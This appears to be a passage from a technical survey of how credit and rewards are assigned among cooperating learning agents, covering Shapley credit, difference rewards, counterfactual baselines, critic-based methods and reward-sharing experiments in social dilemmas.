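*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies agents that each choose which of several teams to join. Agents give up nothing by working, so value is lost only when they join the wrong teams. Each team has diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds no more to a group than it would add to any part of that group. If each team divides its value by Shapley credit, the price of anarchy is at most 2 − 1/n.

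The three bug hunters from the earlier example come close to this limit if there are also two other jobs, each worth 29 and needing one agent. If all three hunt the bug, each receives 30, so none will leave for 29. They produce 90 when they could have produced 148, a ratio of 1.64 compared with the theorem's maximum of 1.67. The other jobs go undone because an extra bug hunter receives credit at its colleagues' expense.

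Augustine and colleagues also considered a seniority rule, which divides the whole total by crediting each agent with what it added when it joined. The first bug hunter would receive 90 and any later one nothing, so the other two agents would take the other jobs. The price of anarchy can still be as high as 2 in other cases, but the best equilibrium is always optimal, whereas under Shapley credit even the best equilibrium can fall short by nearly a factor of 2.

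Seniority rewards complementary effort less well than Shapley credit does. In the two-agent model with g = 0.5, the agent that joins first receives no credit for making the other more productive. It exerts an effort of 1 and the other exerts 1.5. Together they achieve 81% of the possible gain, compared with 89% under Shapley credit.

Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2013), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments*, let each agent spread a fixed budget of effort over several projects, as an AI agent might spread a token allowance. They again assume diminishing returns. If each project pays every agent at least its marginal contribution to that project, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best attainable value. Shapley credit meets this condition. So does dividing a project's value in proportion to the quality of each agent's work, if the value is a concave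 function of total quality.

The proof compares the equilibrium with the best plan:

1. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its part in the best plan.
2. An agent that did switch would receive at least what its new work added to the others' current work.
3. With diminishing returns, these additions sum to at least the value of the best plan minus the current value.
4. The agents' current rewards, which sum to the current value, must therefore be at least that large. So the current value is at least half of the best.

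The result holds even if agents do not know one another's abilities. It also holds for agents that learn by trial and error, provided each does at least as well in the long run as it would have with any single fixed choice.

Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović show that Shapley credit achieves at least a third of the best net gain when cost rises with the square of effort. This is a worst-case bound, and the two-agent model with g = −0.5 kept 96% of the best net gain.

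There is no such guarantee when effort has a flat price, as tokens do. In one of their examples, a project is worth the square root of total effort, each unit of effort costs 1, and agents divide the value in proportion to effort. The best total effort is 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25. Ten agents exert about 0.90 between them, for a net gain of 0.0475, or 19% of the best. With n agents, the fraction of the best net gain they keep is (2n − 1)/n², which happens to be the formula for the equal split in the previous section. The loss there came from too little effort, but here agents exert too much because each gains part of its reward at the others' expense.

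All of these guarantees require diminishing returns. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what can happen without them. Agents A and B share a project worth 1, and C and D share another worth 1. B and C could together produce a huge value H, but only if both devote all their effort to it. Partners split each project's value equally. If B and C are both committed to their smaller projects, neither gains by switching alone, so the four agents produce a total of 2 however large H is. The two agents in Malenfant's game are stuck in the same way when both keep to their local jobs.

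B and C could escape by switching together. The 2018 paper also covers outcomes in which no group can make a joint change that benefits all its members. If each agent receives at least its marginal contribution and no agent lowers the total by joining, these outcomes achieve at least half of the best value, even without diminishing returns. However, such outcomes do not always exist. If efforts are complements, a rule that divides a fixed total also cannot give every agent its marginal contribution, because those contributions add up to more than the total. In a project that needs all n agents, each receives only 1/n of its marginal contribution, and the guarantee falls from one half to 1/(n + 1).

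### Paying from a fixed budget

In the studies above, the amount to divide grows with the agents' output. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a platform with a fixed budget. Each agent decides whether to take part, at a cost the platform does not know. The paper mentions a real case, Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents. Parallel's Index programme pays publishers and other sources according to their estimated Shapley value when agents use their work.

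If the platform divides its whole budget in proportion to Shapley credit, the agents may never settle on who takes part. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this with a four-agent example that has diminishing returns. In one version of it, scaled here to whole numbers, the agents would produce 20, 17, 48 and 41 alone. Some of their work overlaps, which reduces the total by 2 if agents 1 and 2 both take part, by 5 for agents 2 and 3, by 10 for agents 2 and 4, and by 31 for agents 3 and 4. Taking part costs the four agents 25%, 16.7%, 20% and 33.3% of the budget. Agent 3 always finds it worthwhile, but the others keep changing their minds:

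| Taking part | Next move | That agent's share of the budget | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Agent 2 joins | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 1 leaves | 24.4% | 25% |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 4 joins | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Agent 2 leaves | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 1 joins | 25.6% | 25% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Agent 4 leaves | 32.7% | 33.3% |

After the last move, only agents 1 and 3 remain, and the cycle starts again. No other set of agents is stable. Agent 4 adds nothing when it joins agents 2 and 3, which already produce 60 together, but it receives 34% of the budget because it would have added something to a smaller group.

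Anagnostides and colleagues propose basing payments on marginal contributions instead. If S is the set of agents taking part and B is the budget, agent i receives

B × [ v(S) − v(S without i) ] / v(S)

With diminishing returns, these payments never exceed the budget, though they may leave some of it unspent. (Without the scaling by B/v(S), each payment would be a difference reward, and the total would not be fixed.) An agent with cost cᵢ gains by joining exactly when

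v(S with i) × (1 − cᵢ/B) > v(S)

Multiplying the team's value by (1 − cᵢ/B) for each participating agent i gives a product that rises whenever an agent joins or leaves for its own benefit. There are finitely many possible teams, so these moves must eventually stop. In the four-agent example, they stop either at agents 1 and 3, who produce 68, or at agents 2 and 3, who produce 60. The budget could support a value of up to 78.

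The price of anarchy under this rule is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. If no agent's cost exceeds 1% of the budget, the bound is 2.01, so the platform gets at least about half of the best value it can afford. No deterministic rule that ignores private costs can guarantee better than a factor of 2, even if the agents' contributions simply add up.

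Shapley payments can work reasonably well even without a stable outcome. If agents learn by trial and error as described above, and individual costs are small, the average value they produce is also about half of the optimum or more. The stability of the marginal rule is partly theoretical, because agents may need exponentially many moves to reach a stable outcome. The factor of 2 applies only when each agent either takes part or stays out. When agents choose among many actions, the loss under the best possible rule grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

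### Agents that copy themselves

Shapley credit depends on who counts as one agent. If one of the three bug hunters registers a copy of itself, the fix is still worth 90, but the credit is now split among four identical agents, who get 22.5 each. The agent with the copy collects 45 instead of 30, and the other two lose 7.5 each. With nine copies, the agent would collect 75.

Han and colleagues proved that this works whenever the team's value has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. As the agent adds copies, its total Shapley credit never falls and approaches the value the agent could produce alone. The first copy brings the largest gain.

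In their example, an agent adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second, and 1 if it joins third. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley credit is the plain average, 2. If the agent makes one copy of itself, only the first of the two to join adds anything. The first of two tends to join earlier than a single agent would, so the weights on 3, 2 and 1 change from ⅓ each to ½, ⅓ and ⅙. The combined credit of the agent and its copy is then 7/3.

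Some rules don't reward copying. The Banzhaf value averages an agent's contributions to every group of the others, with equal weight on each group. Han and colleagues show that under this rule, an agent's first copy leaves its total unchanged and further copies reduce it. Paying each agent its marginal contribution to the full team penalizes copying more, because once a copy exists, neither it nor the original adds anything to the rest of the team. Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which puts less weight on small groups and may leave part of the team's value unassigned.

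The bug hunters are identical, so any rule that treats identical agents equally and hands out the whole 90 must give each of them 90/n. An agent can then raise its total from 30 to 45 by adding a copy of itself. To resist copying, a rule must leave some value unassigned or treat identical agents differently. The seniority rule treats them differently by giving nothing to a copy that joins after the original, but this gives agents a reason to rush to join first.

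When agents' work is complementary, adding an exact copy of an agent reduces its credit. If one of the three pipeline builders has an interchangeable copy, the team can do without either one, and the two together get a Shapley credit of 15, down from the 30 that the builder got alone. But a builder can gain by dividing its job between two sub-agents that are both necessary. The pipeline then has four necessary members, each with a credit of 22.5, so the builder gets 45 for the same work.

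Many AI agents can easily start sub-agents, so both tactics are open to them. Training an agent on the sum of its sub-agents' Shapley credits could teach it to start more of them than the task needs. The designer can prevent this by treating an agent and all its sub-agents as a single player, if it is clear who started each one. That is harder when agents have different owners, because one owner can register under several names. Removing exact duplicates would not be enough, since an owner can make each copy slightly different.

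## Difference rewards and full marginal credit

The rules in the previous section start from a total and divide it. A *difference reward* has no total to respect, because it gives each agent its whole marginal contribution:

Dᵢ = V − V₋ᵢ

V₋ᵢ is the *counterfactual baseline*, the team value that would have resulted had agent i been absent or acted in some default way.

Agent i's effort does not affect the baseline, so its reward rises with its effort at the full rate ∂V/∂eᵢ, as Holmström's proof requires. The same is true of any baseline that agent i cannot affect, including one that depends on the other agents or on luck, because it changes the agent's total reward but not what the agent gains by working harder.

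In the two-agent model, agent 2 alone would produce e2, so agent 1's difference reward is

D₁ = (e1 + e2 + g·e1·e2) − e2 = e1 + g·e1·e2

One more unit of effort raises agent 1's reward by 1 + g·e2, which is also the team's gain. With g = 0.5, both agents choose the efficient effort of 2. Each receives 2 + 0.5·2·2 = 4, so their rewards total 8, while the team's value is 6.

| g | Effort of each agent | Team value | Reward of each agent | Total handed out |
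|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Effort is efficient in every row. The total is too large when efforts are complements, and too small when they are substitutes.

A shared reward, which gives every agent the whole of V, is a difference reward with a baseline of zero. It creates the same incentive, but the rewards in the last row would total 12. If the agents knew exactly what their effort added, the only reason to prefer one baseline to another would be to save money. Agents that learn from experience don't know this, so the baseline matters a great deal for them.

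### Alignment and ease of learning

In the late 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on systems of many learning agents, such as network routers, with little central control. Wolpert and Tumer asked in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) which reward each agent should pursue for the whole system to do well. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer gave two criteria for choosing it in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999).

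One requirement is alignment with team value, meaning that when a single agent changes its action, its reward should rise if team value rises and fall if team value falls. Wolpert and colleagues warn against a weaker but plausible condition, that any change which benefits every agent must also raise team value. Every rule whose rewards add up to team value meets the weaker condition, and such a rule can still lead the agents to a very poor result.

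Alignment depends only on whether an agent's reward moves in the same direction as the team's total, V, and not on how much it moves, so an equal share, V/n, is aligned. As with the fixed shares discussed earlier, alignment is enough only for agents that bear no private costs.

The other criterion is learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with everyone else's. Suppose each of 100 agents adds either 1 or 0 to team value, choosing at random. Under a shared reward, an agent's own choice changes its reward by 1, while the total from the other 99 agents has a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would have to try each option about 200 times before the difference in average reward reached two standard errors. A difference reward removes the other agents' contributions, so here one trial of each option is enough.

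Two baselines are common. The first replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, often doing nothing. The resulting reward is called the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The second baseline averages over the actions the agent might have taken, which gives the Aristocrat Utility. In the example with 100 agents, an agent earns 1 for contributing and 0 for not contributing under the first baseline, and 0.5 and −0.5 under the second.

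In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert show that both are aligned and that the average-action baseline gives the best learnability, under mild approximations. They tested this on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the chosen devices' errors cancel out. With 100 devices, agents on the shared reward learned slowly and did worse than a simple greedy search, while agents on the average-action reward did better than the search. With 1,000 devices, agents on the average-action reward did up to 20 times better than the search.

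### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest, at about 2.2, when six agents come. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably serve in a week, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

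All agents used the same simple learning method, and only the reward differed:

| Reward | What an agent receives | Value of the week in a typical run, at week 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | The week's value minus its value without this agent | 13.05 |
| Global reward | The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| Evenly divided reward | Its night's value divided by that night's attendance | 3.25 |

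The agents found the best arrangement with the difference reward, but with the evenly divided reward they spread out across the seven nights, about 24 to a night, so every night was overcrowded.

An agent on the night with 132 visitors gets an even share of practically zero. If it moves to a night with six others, its share there is e^(−7/6), or 0.31, so under the divided reward it moves. But adding a seventh visitor lowers that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. The agent's difference reward would be −0.03 for moving and almost exactly zero for staying, so under the difference reward it stays. An agent that moves under the divided reward takes most of its credit from the others, much like the third search in the maze example.

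The global reward is aligned, but agents learned slowly from it. They took 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues calculated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable. They also found that the global reward worked well when there were few agents.

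Longer training overcame the noise in the global reward but worsened results under the evenly divided reward, because the agents learned the wrong behavior more thoroughly.

### Paying out more than the team produces

In the two-agent example with g = 0.5, somebody has to supply the extra 2. A designer could charge each agent a fixed fee of 1, which reduces the total reward to 6 without changing the agents' incentives. But the total reward matches team value only while both agents exert 2. If agent 1 reduces its effort to 1.995, team value is 5.99 and the agents receive 5.985 between them, leaving 0.005 undistributed.

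With two agents whose work interacts, no baseline solves this. The rewards add up to V at every effort level only if the two baselines do too. Agent 1's baseline can depend only on e2, and agent 2's only on e1, so their sum can't contain the interaction term g·e1·e2. Suitable baselines sometimes exist for larger teams. If three agents produce value only in pairs, so that V = e1·e2 + e1·e3 + e2·e3, the designer can subtract from each agent's difference reward what the other two produce together. The difference rewards add up to 2V and the subtractions to V, so the final rewards add up to V. Each agent keeps its full marginal incentive because its own effort doesn't change the amount subtracted. The designer must be able to measure what each pair produces, and the method fails for any value that needs all the agents at once.

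*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) proves that, for agents choosing which resources to use, any credit rule guaranteed to produce an equilibrium is equivalent to a weighted form of Shapley credit, calculated on some value function. If the rule must also balance the budget, that function has to be the true team value. Marginal contribution corresponds to a different function. It gives up budget balance but makes the best outcome an equilibrium. It also takes much less computation than Shapley credit, because it needs only the team's value with and without the agent.

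Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that requiring credit to add up to the total can distort choices even when agents have no reason to avoid effort. Suppose a programmer can build a feature on a colleague's library or write it from scratch. The first version is worth 100, all of it due to the library, and the second is worth 10, all of it due to the programmer. The programmer gets 10 for the worse version and nothing for the better one under any credit rule that hands out exactly the value of the finished version, gives nothing to people who contribute to neither version, and is additive, meaning that credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each. The fraction of value lost can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the same result holds under a weaker condition than additivity.

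Without that condition, a working rule is possible. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest splitting the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version. The programmer then gets 50 for using the library and 5 for starting from scratch. Half the value is enough incentive because the model has no private costs.

A designer has to accept these compromises only where credits must add up to the team's value, as payments in money or compute must. Scaling the payments down to fit a budget, as Anagnostides and colleagues do, also reduces what an agent earns for extra effort. A training signal has no such limit, so it can give each agent a credit of 4 for a team value of 6, even though the credits then total more than 6. Wolpert and Tumer pointed out early on that the designer of artificial agents chooses their entire "psychology", whereas a government in a human economy can only add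 incentives to the wishes people already have.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) write in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that most research on designing rewards for such agents has nevertheless assumed budget balance, a constraint they call "unwarranted" when the agents are part of an engineered system.

### Efficient effort is one equilibrium among several

When one agent changes its effort under a difference reward, its reward minus its private cost changes by exactly as much as the team's surplus. When every agent's effort is efficient, no change can increase the surplus, so no agent can gain by changing its effort alone. Efficient effort is therefore always an equilibrium, though there may also be worse ones.

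Suppose a task is worth 10 if two agents both act and nothing otherwise. Acting has a cost of 6 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, so the pair gains 2 if both act. Under an equal split, agent 1 would receive 5 and would refuse to act. Under difference rewards, each agent receives 10 because the task fails if either one doesn't act, so both acting is an equilibrium. Neither acting is also an equilibrium, because an agent that acts alone bears its cost and earns nothing. A shared reward that gives each agent the full 10 has the same two equilibria.

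Agents that learn by trial and error may well end up in the bad outcome. If each tries acting 5% of the time, they both act in only one trial out of 400. Acting raises agent 2's average reward only if its partner acts at least 20% of the time, and agent 1's only if its partner acts at least 60% of the time. At 5%, acting lowers the average reward of both agents, so they learn to stop.

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) deals with such "tightly coupled" tasks by adding rewards for coordinated exploration. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes an older method, D++, which changes the counterfactual by adding imagined copies of an agent and measuring how the team's score would change. In the example, a lone agent with one imagined copy would complete the task, so it gets credit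 for acting before its partner has learned to. The drawback is that the agent also gets credit for effort that has not yet achieved anything.

Ramaswamy and colleagues worked out how bad the other equilibria can be when each agent picks a site to cover and a site counts only once, however many agents cover it. Suppose agent 1 can cover site A, worth 100, or B, worth 99, and agent 2 can cover A or C, worth 1. The best plan sends agent 1 to B and agent 2 to A, for a total of 199. But if agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at C, the total is 101 and neither gains by moving. Agent 1's reward would fall from 100 to 99, and agent 2's would fall from 1 to 0 because A is already covered. Rewarding agents by marginal contribution can lose up to half of the best plan's value, a price of anarchy of 2.

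The agents would no longer be stuck if duplicated work earned some credit. For teams in which at most ten agents can choose the same site, one rule that Ramaswamy and colleagues examine gives two agents at the same site 41.8% of its value each. Agent 2 would then move to A for a credit of 41.8, agent 1 would leave for B, and the team's total value would reach 199. In large teams, the best rule of this kind guarantees at least 63% of the attainable value in every equilibrium.

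The same payment can also lower the team's total. If both agents can choose between A and a site worth 40, both go to A and collect 41.8 each, and the team gets 100 when it could have had 140. Under marginal contribution, the second agent would go to the other site. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that when an agent knows only which sites it can choose and how many others are at each, marginal contribution is the only rule that always makes the best plan an equilibrium. Any rule with a better guarantee for the worst equilibrium gives up some value in the best one, and the rule that guarantees 63% may achieve no more than 63% even in its best equilibrium. Telling each agent a little more, roughly the value of the best site still uncovered, lets the designer switch between the two rules and get both guarantees.

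The best rule also depends on what the agents can see. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) reports that when agents cannot see one another at all, no rule has a better worst case than marginal contribution in these covering problems.

### When an agent can move its own baseline

Everything so far assumes that an agent cannot affect its baseline. In work that takes several steps, it often can.

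Suppose agent A can share its notes with agent B before they finish a task together. The notes raise team value from 10 to 12. They also make B less dependent on A, because if A then stopped helping, B would achieve 9 with the notes but only 2 without them.

| A's choice | Team value | Value if A stops helping later | Credit for A's later step | Credit with all of A's actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
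| Withhold the notes | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Share the notes | 12 | 9 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

If the designer computes A's credit only on its later step, sharing its notes cuts that credit from 8 to 3, so A has an incentive to withhold them. The credit falls because the notes help the team do better without A's later step, and this baseline subtracts that improvement from A's credit. If the designer instead removes all of A's actions, including sharing the notes, the baseline is 2 whether or not A shares. A then gets 10 for sharing and 8 for withholding, and the difference of 2 equals the team's gain from sharing.

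The problem affects real training methods. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) calculate a difference reward at every step and train each action on the sum of the agent's difference rewards from that step on. Each baseline starts from the situation at that step, which the agent's earlier actions helped to create. Since they use the average-action baseline, the credit for A's later step averages zero over A's own choices, with or without the notes, so on average A would learn nothing about the later value of sharing. Their proof that the baseline does not change the average training update treats later situations as fixed, when an earlier action can change them. The problem does little harm where actions have mostly immediate effects.

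Wolpert and colleagues had already included the remedy in their definition. Their theorem on alignment requires the designer to reset everything an agent influences, which they call its effect set, not just its last action. For A, that includes whatever B did with the notes. The designer only has to work out which parts to reset, not how the team would have carried on without A. In the bar experiment, the agents barely influenced one another's later choices, so resetting only an agent's own picks was close enough to resetting its whole effect set.

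In teams of language models, a designer can rerun the work without one agent. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes replaying the record of a run up to the removed agent's first turn, then having the remaining agents write new messages, so that the new run contains nothing the removed agent wrote. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar precaution, generating the counterfactual answer independently of what the agent has just written.

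A designer can also judge one decision at a time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, go back to the moment before a message, replace it with an alternative, and let the team finish. By this measure, sharing the notes is worth 12 − 10 = 2 more than withholding them. They point out that comparing against a run without the agent would shift the credit for all its options at that moment by the same amount, so the options would rank in the same order. They compare each message with the average result of the alternatives, excluding the message itself because a good message would otherwise raise the standard for judging it.

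The difference reward for the programmer with the library also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline removes the programmer's own code but keeps the decision to use the library, the reward is 100 − 100 = 0 for the better version and 10 − 0 = 10 for the worse. If the baseline is a world in which the programmer built nothing, the rewards are 100 and 10.

Research on preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects distinguishes the same two baselines, though both are useful there. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares a baseline in which the agent never acted with one in which it skipped only its last action. Under the first baseline, an agent that has taken a vase off a conveyor belt can be led to put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

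### Learned and replayed counterfactuals

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what the team's result would have been if an agent had acted differently. When the task can't be rerun, a common approach is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict that result. The best-known example is COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). Its critic predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could take. To credit the agent, COMA takes the prediction for the action it chose and subtracts the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one.

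Castellini and colleagues argue that a critic like COMA's is hard to train because it learns partly from its own changing predictions and has to cover every combination of the agents' actions. They instead calculate difference rewards directly from the reward function, or from a model of it, and report better results than COMA, especially with more agents.

Moghaddasi tested how accurate a critic's credit is in a wildfire simulator that can restart from any moment with the same random events. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) try to contain a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. To compute a difference reward, the simulator replays one step without the water or firebreak that an agent just placed. The agent's credit is the burning that its placement prevented. When each replay used new random events instead, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large.

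The burn score measures how long the map burned, and lower is better. The first three rows below use the same learning method and differ only in the reward, with eight training runs each. In the second column of scores, ground crews also had to carry water and could start firebreaks from burned ground.

| Reward | Burn score | Burn score with both rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the whole team | 26.6% | 21.2% |
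| Local, for any treatment on or next to burning cells | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% | – |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight pairs of runs under the standard rules. Agents give up nothing of their own by acting here, and the shared reward already includes everything that an agent's action adds, so the shared reward's worse score is evidence of a noisy signal rather than too small a share. The local reward is less noisy, but it rewards treatment that saves nothing and rewards two agents for treating the same cell. Under the difference reward, two agents that apply the same treatment to the same cells both get zero.

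The critics explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's total reward, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as untrained critics did. One agent's choice usually changes the total only slightly, so a critic can predict the total almost correctly even when its estimate of that choice's effect is far off. In this test, half of the agents' policies had also stopped changing by the end of COMA-style training, and removing the setting that caused this did not improve the result.

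Replaying a single step leaves out delayed effects, so a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later earns nothing. This reward also carries a risk like the one in the notes example, because an agent that puts a fire out early cannot earn credit for fighting it later. The team still did best with this reward, so the risk cannot have mattered much here. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps, which would credit a firebreak for the spread it blocks.

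### Agents that act in sequence

Many teams of language models work in a fixed order, with each agent reading what the earlier ones wrote. A baseline that holds the other agents' actions fixed is wrong for such a team, because part of an early agent's value comes from how later agents respond. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the average-action baseline to this case. It takes earlier agents' actions as given and compares the reward expected after an agent's action with the average over all the actions that agent might have taken, letting later agents respond to each. If A shares its notes half the time, the baseline is 11, so A's credit is 12 − 11 = 1 for sharing and 10 − 11 = −1 for withholding.

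To avoid running the team again for every alternative action, COSAC fits a simple formula to the rewards already collected, with one term for each agent's action. It then samples how later agents would respond to an alternative and uses the formula to estimate the reward. In simulated tasks with known answers and two agents, COSAC did slightly worse than giving every agent the same credit. With ten agents it did better, falling short of the best possible reward by 0.102, compared with 0.125 for equal credit.

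Some team rewards cannot be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. Suppose two agents each choose odd or even, and the team gets 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The rewards for the two matching outcomes total 2, and those for the two mismatched outcomes total −2. A sum of separate terms would make these totals equal, because each would include the same four terms, one for each choice by each agent. On a game of this kind, the basic version of COSAC did worse than uniform credit, with a shortfall of 0.144 compared with 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of these terms can grow very quickly in larger teams.

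Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models, which answered ten science questions in turn and received a reward for agreeing on the right answer. COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 17% compared with the best alternative. When the reward depended instead on each agent's own correctness, uniform credit ended slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

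In a second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short programs, and only the final program received a score. COSAC's shortfall was 61% lower than uniform credit's, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the shortfall was 24% lower. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC's main benefit in this test was faster learning.

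## Reinforcement-learning experiments on how much reward to share

Researchers have trained agents with different degrees of reward sharing, from keeping all of their own reward to receiving the whole team's reward, to find out how much sharing is needed for cooperation and how it affects learning.

### Keeping part of a reward and passing on the rest

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied *reward transfer*, in which agents commit in advance to pass fixed fractions of their future rewards to one another. In the simplest version, every agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, agent i ends up with

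r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

These transfers don't change the total reward. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a player that defects gets a reward of 1, and a player that cooperates gives the other player a reward of 3. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

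Now let each player keep s and pass on 1 − s. A player that defects keeps only s of the 1 it earns. If it cooperates, the other player earns 3 and passes back 3(1 − s). The two choices are worth the same when

s = 3(1 − s), which gives s = 3/4

Cooperation is better at any smaller s, so the self-interest level is 3/4.

With three players, each one passes (1 − s)/2 of its reward to each of the other two. If cooperating gives each of them 1.5, the cooperator gets back 2 × 1.5 × (1 − s)/2, or 1.5(1 − s). Setting this equal to s gives a level of 3/5. In general, if cooperating gives the others c in total and defecting earns d, the level is c/(c + d(n − 1)). It falls as the group grows because each beneficiary sends a smaller part of its gain back to the agent that caused it.

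A more targeted contract can avoid this. Suppose the players stand in a circle and each player's cooperation gives the whole benefit of 3 to one neighbour. If each player passes reward only to the neighbour that helps it, everyone can keep 3/4 of their own reward, however large the group is.

| Players | Fraction kept if everyone pays everyone equally | Fraction kept in the circle if each pays only its helper |
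|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

The level never falls below 1/n. At 1/n, every agent receives the same fraction of the group's total reward, so each does best when the total is largest. Like the refund of recorded costs described earlier, the contract pools costs as well as gains, because the reward that players exchange includes the 1 that a player gives up by cooperating.

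The contract would be much weaker if cooperating still gave the others 3 in total but took effort worth 1 that only the cooperator bore. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) were at least 1. Two players could each keep up to 2/3 of their own rewards, three players could keep up to 1/3, and four would have to pass on everything. With five players, no equal exchange would work, because a cooperator would get back at most 0.75 for its effort of 1, even though each act of cooperation would create a surplus of 2.

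Willis and colleagues also assume that more cooperation is always better for the group. In their three-player counterexample, the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If everyone keeps 3/5 of their reward, each of the three best outcomes is an equilibrium, but nothing determines which player should not cooperate. Unequal transfers can make each player's action in one chosen outcome their best choice whatever the others do, but some players then keep only 3/11 of their reward.

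### Games played over many steps

In a game with two choices per player, the level follows from a little algebra. In games that last for thousands of steps, cooperation comes in degrees and somebody has to estimate the level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this in three simulated worlds:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.
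- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent earns nothing directly for cleaning.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, green ones, worth 2 split among everyone, and blue ones, worth 3 split among everyone except the eater. A fourth kind destroys red mushrooms. Eating one kind makes more of that kind grow.

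Each agent learned separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Willis and colleagues began training with one agent that kept all its reward and added the others one at a time. They then lowered the fraction kept in stages, with 9,000 episodes at each stage and five independent runs. The agents had already learned to be selfish, which made the test harder, so success at a given fraction was stronger evidence that selfish behaviour could not survive there.

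Commons Harvest went well with two to four selfish agents and collapsed with five to seven. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple, while its share of the lost regrowth shrinks as the group grows. The total reward recovered once the agents exchanged enough:

| Fraction kept | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
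| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is the largest fraction whose average total is not statistically worse than the best one. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent that keeps 29% passes about 12% to each of the other six, so its own apple counts about two and a half times as much as another agent's. Willis and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.1 and so rejected 0.29 for Clean Up, which had a p-value of 0.06. The more common threshold of 0.05 would have moved the Clean Up estimate up to the same range as for Commons Harvest.

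In one recording of Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time, picking no apples and getting its reward from its share of what the other two picked.

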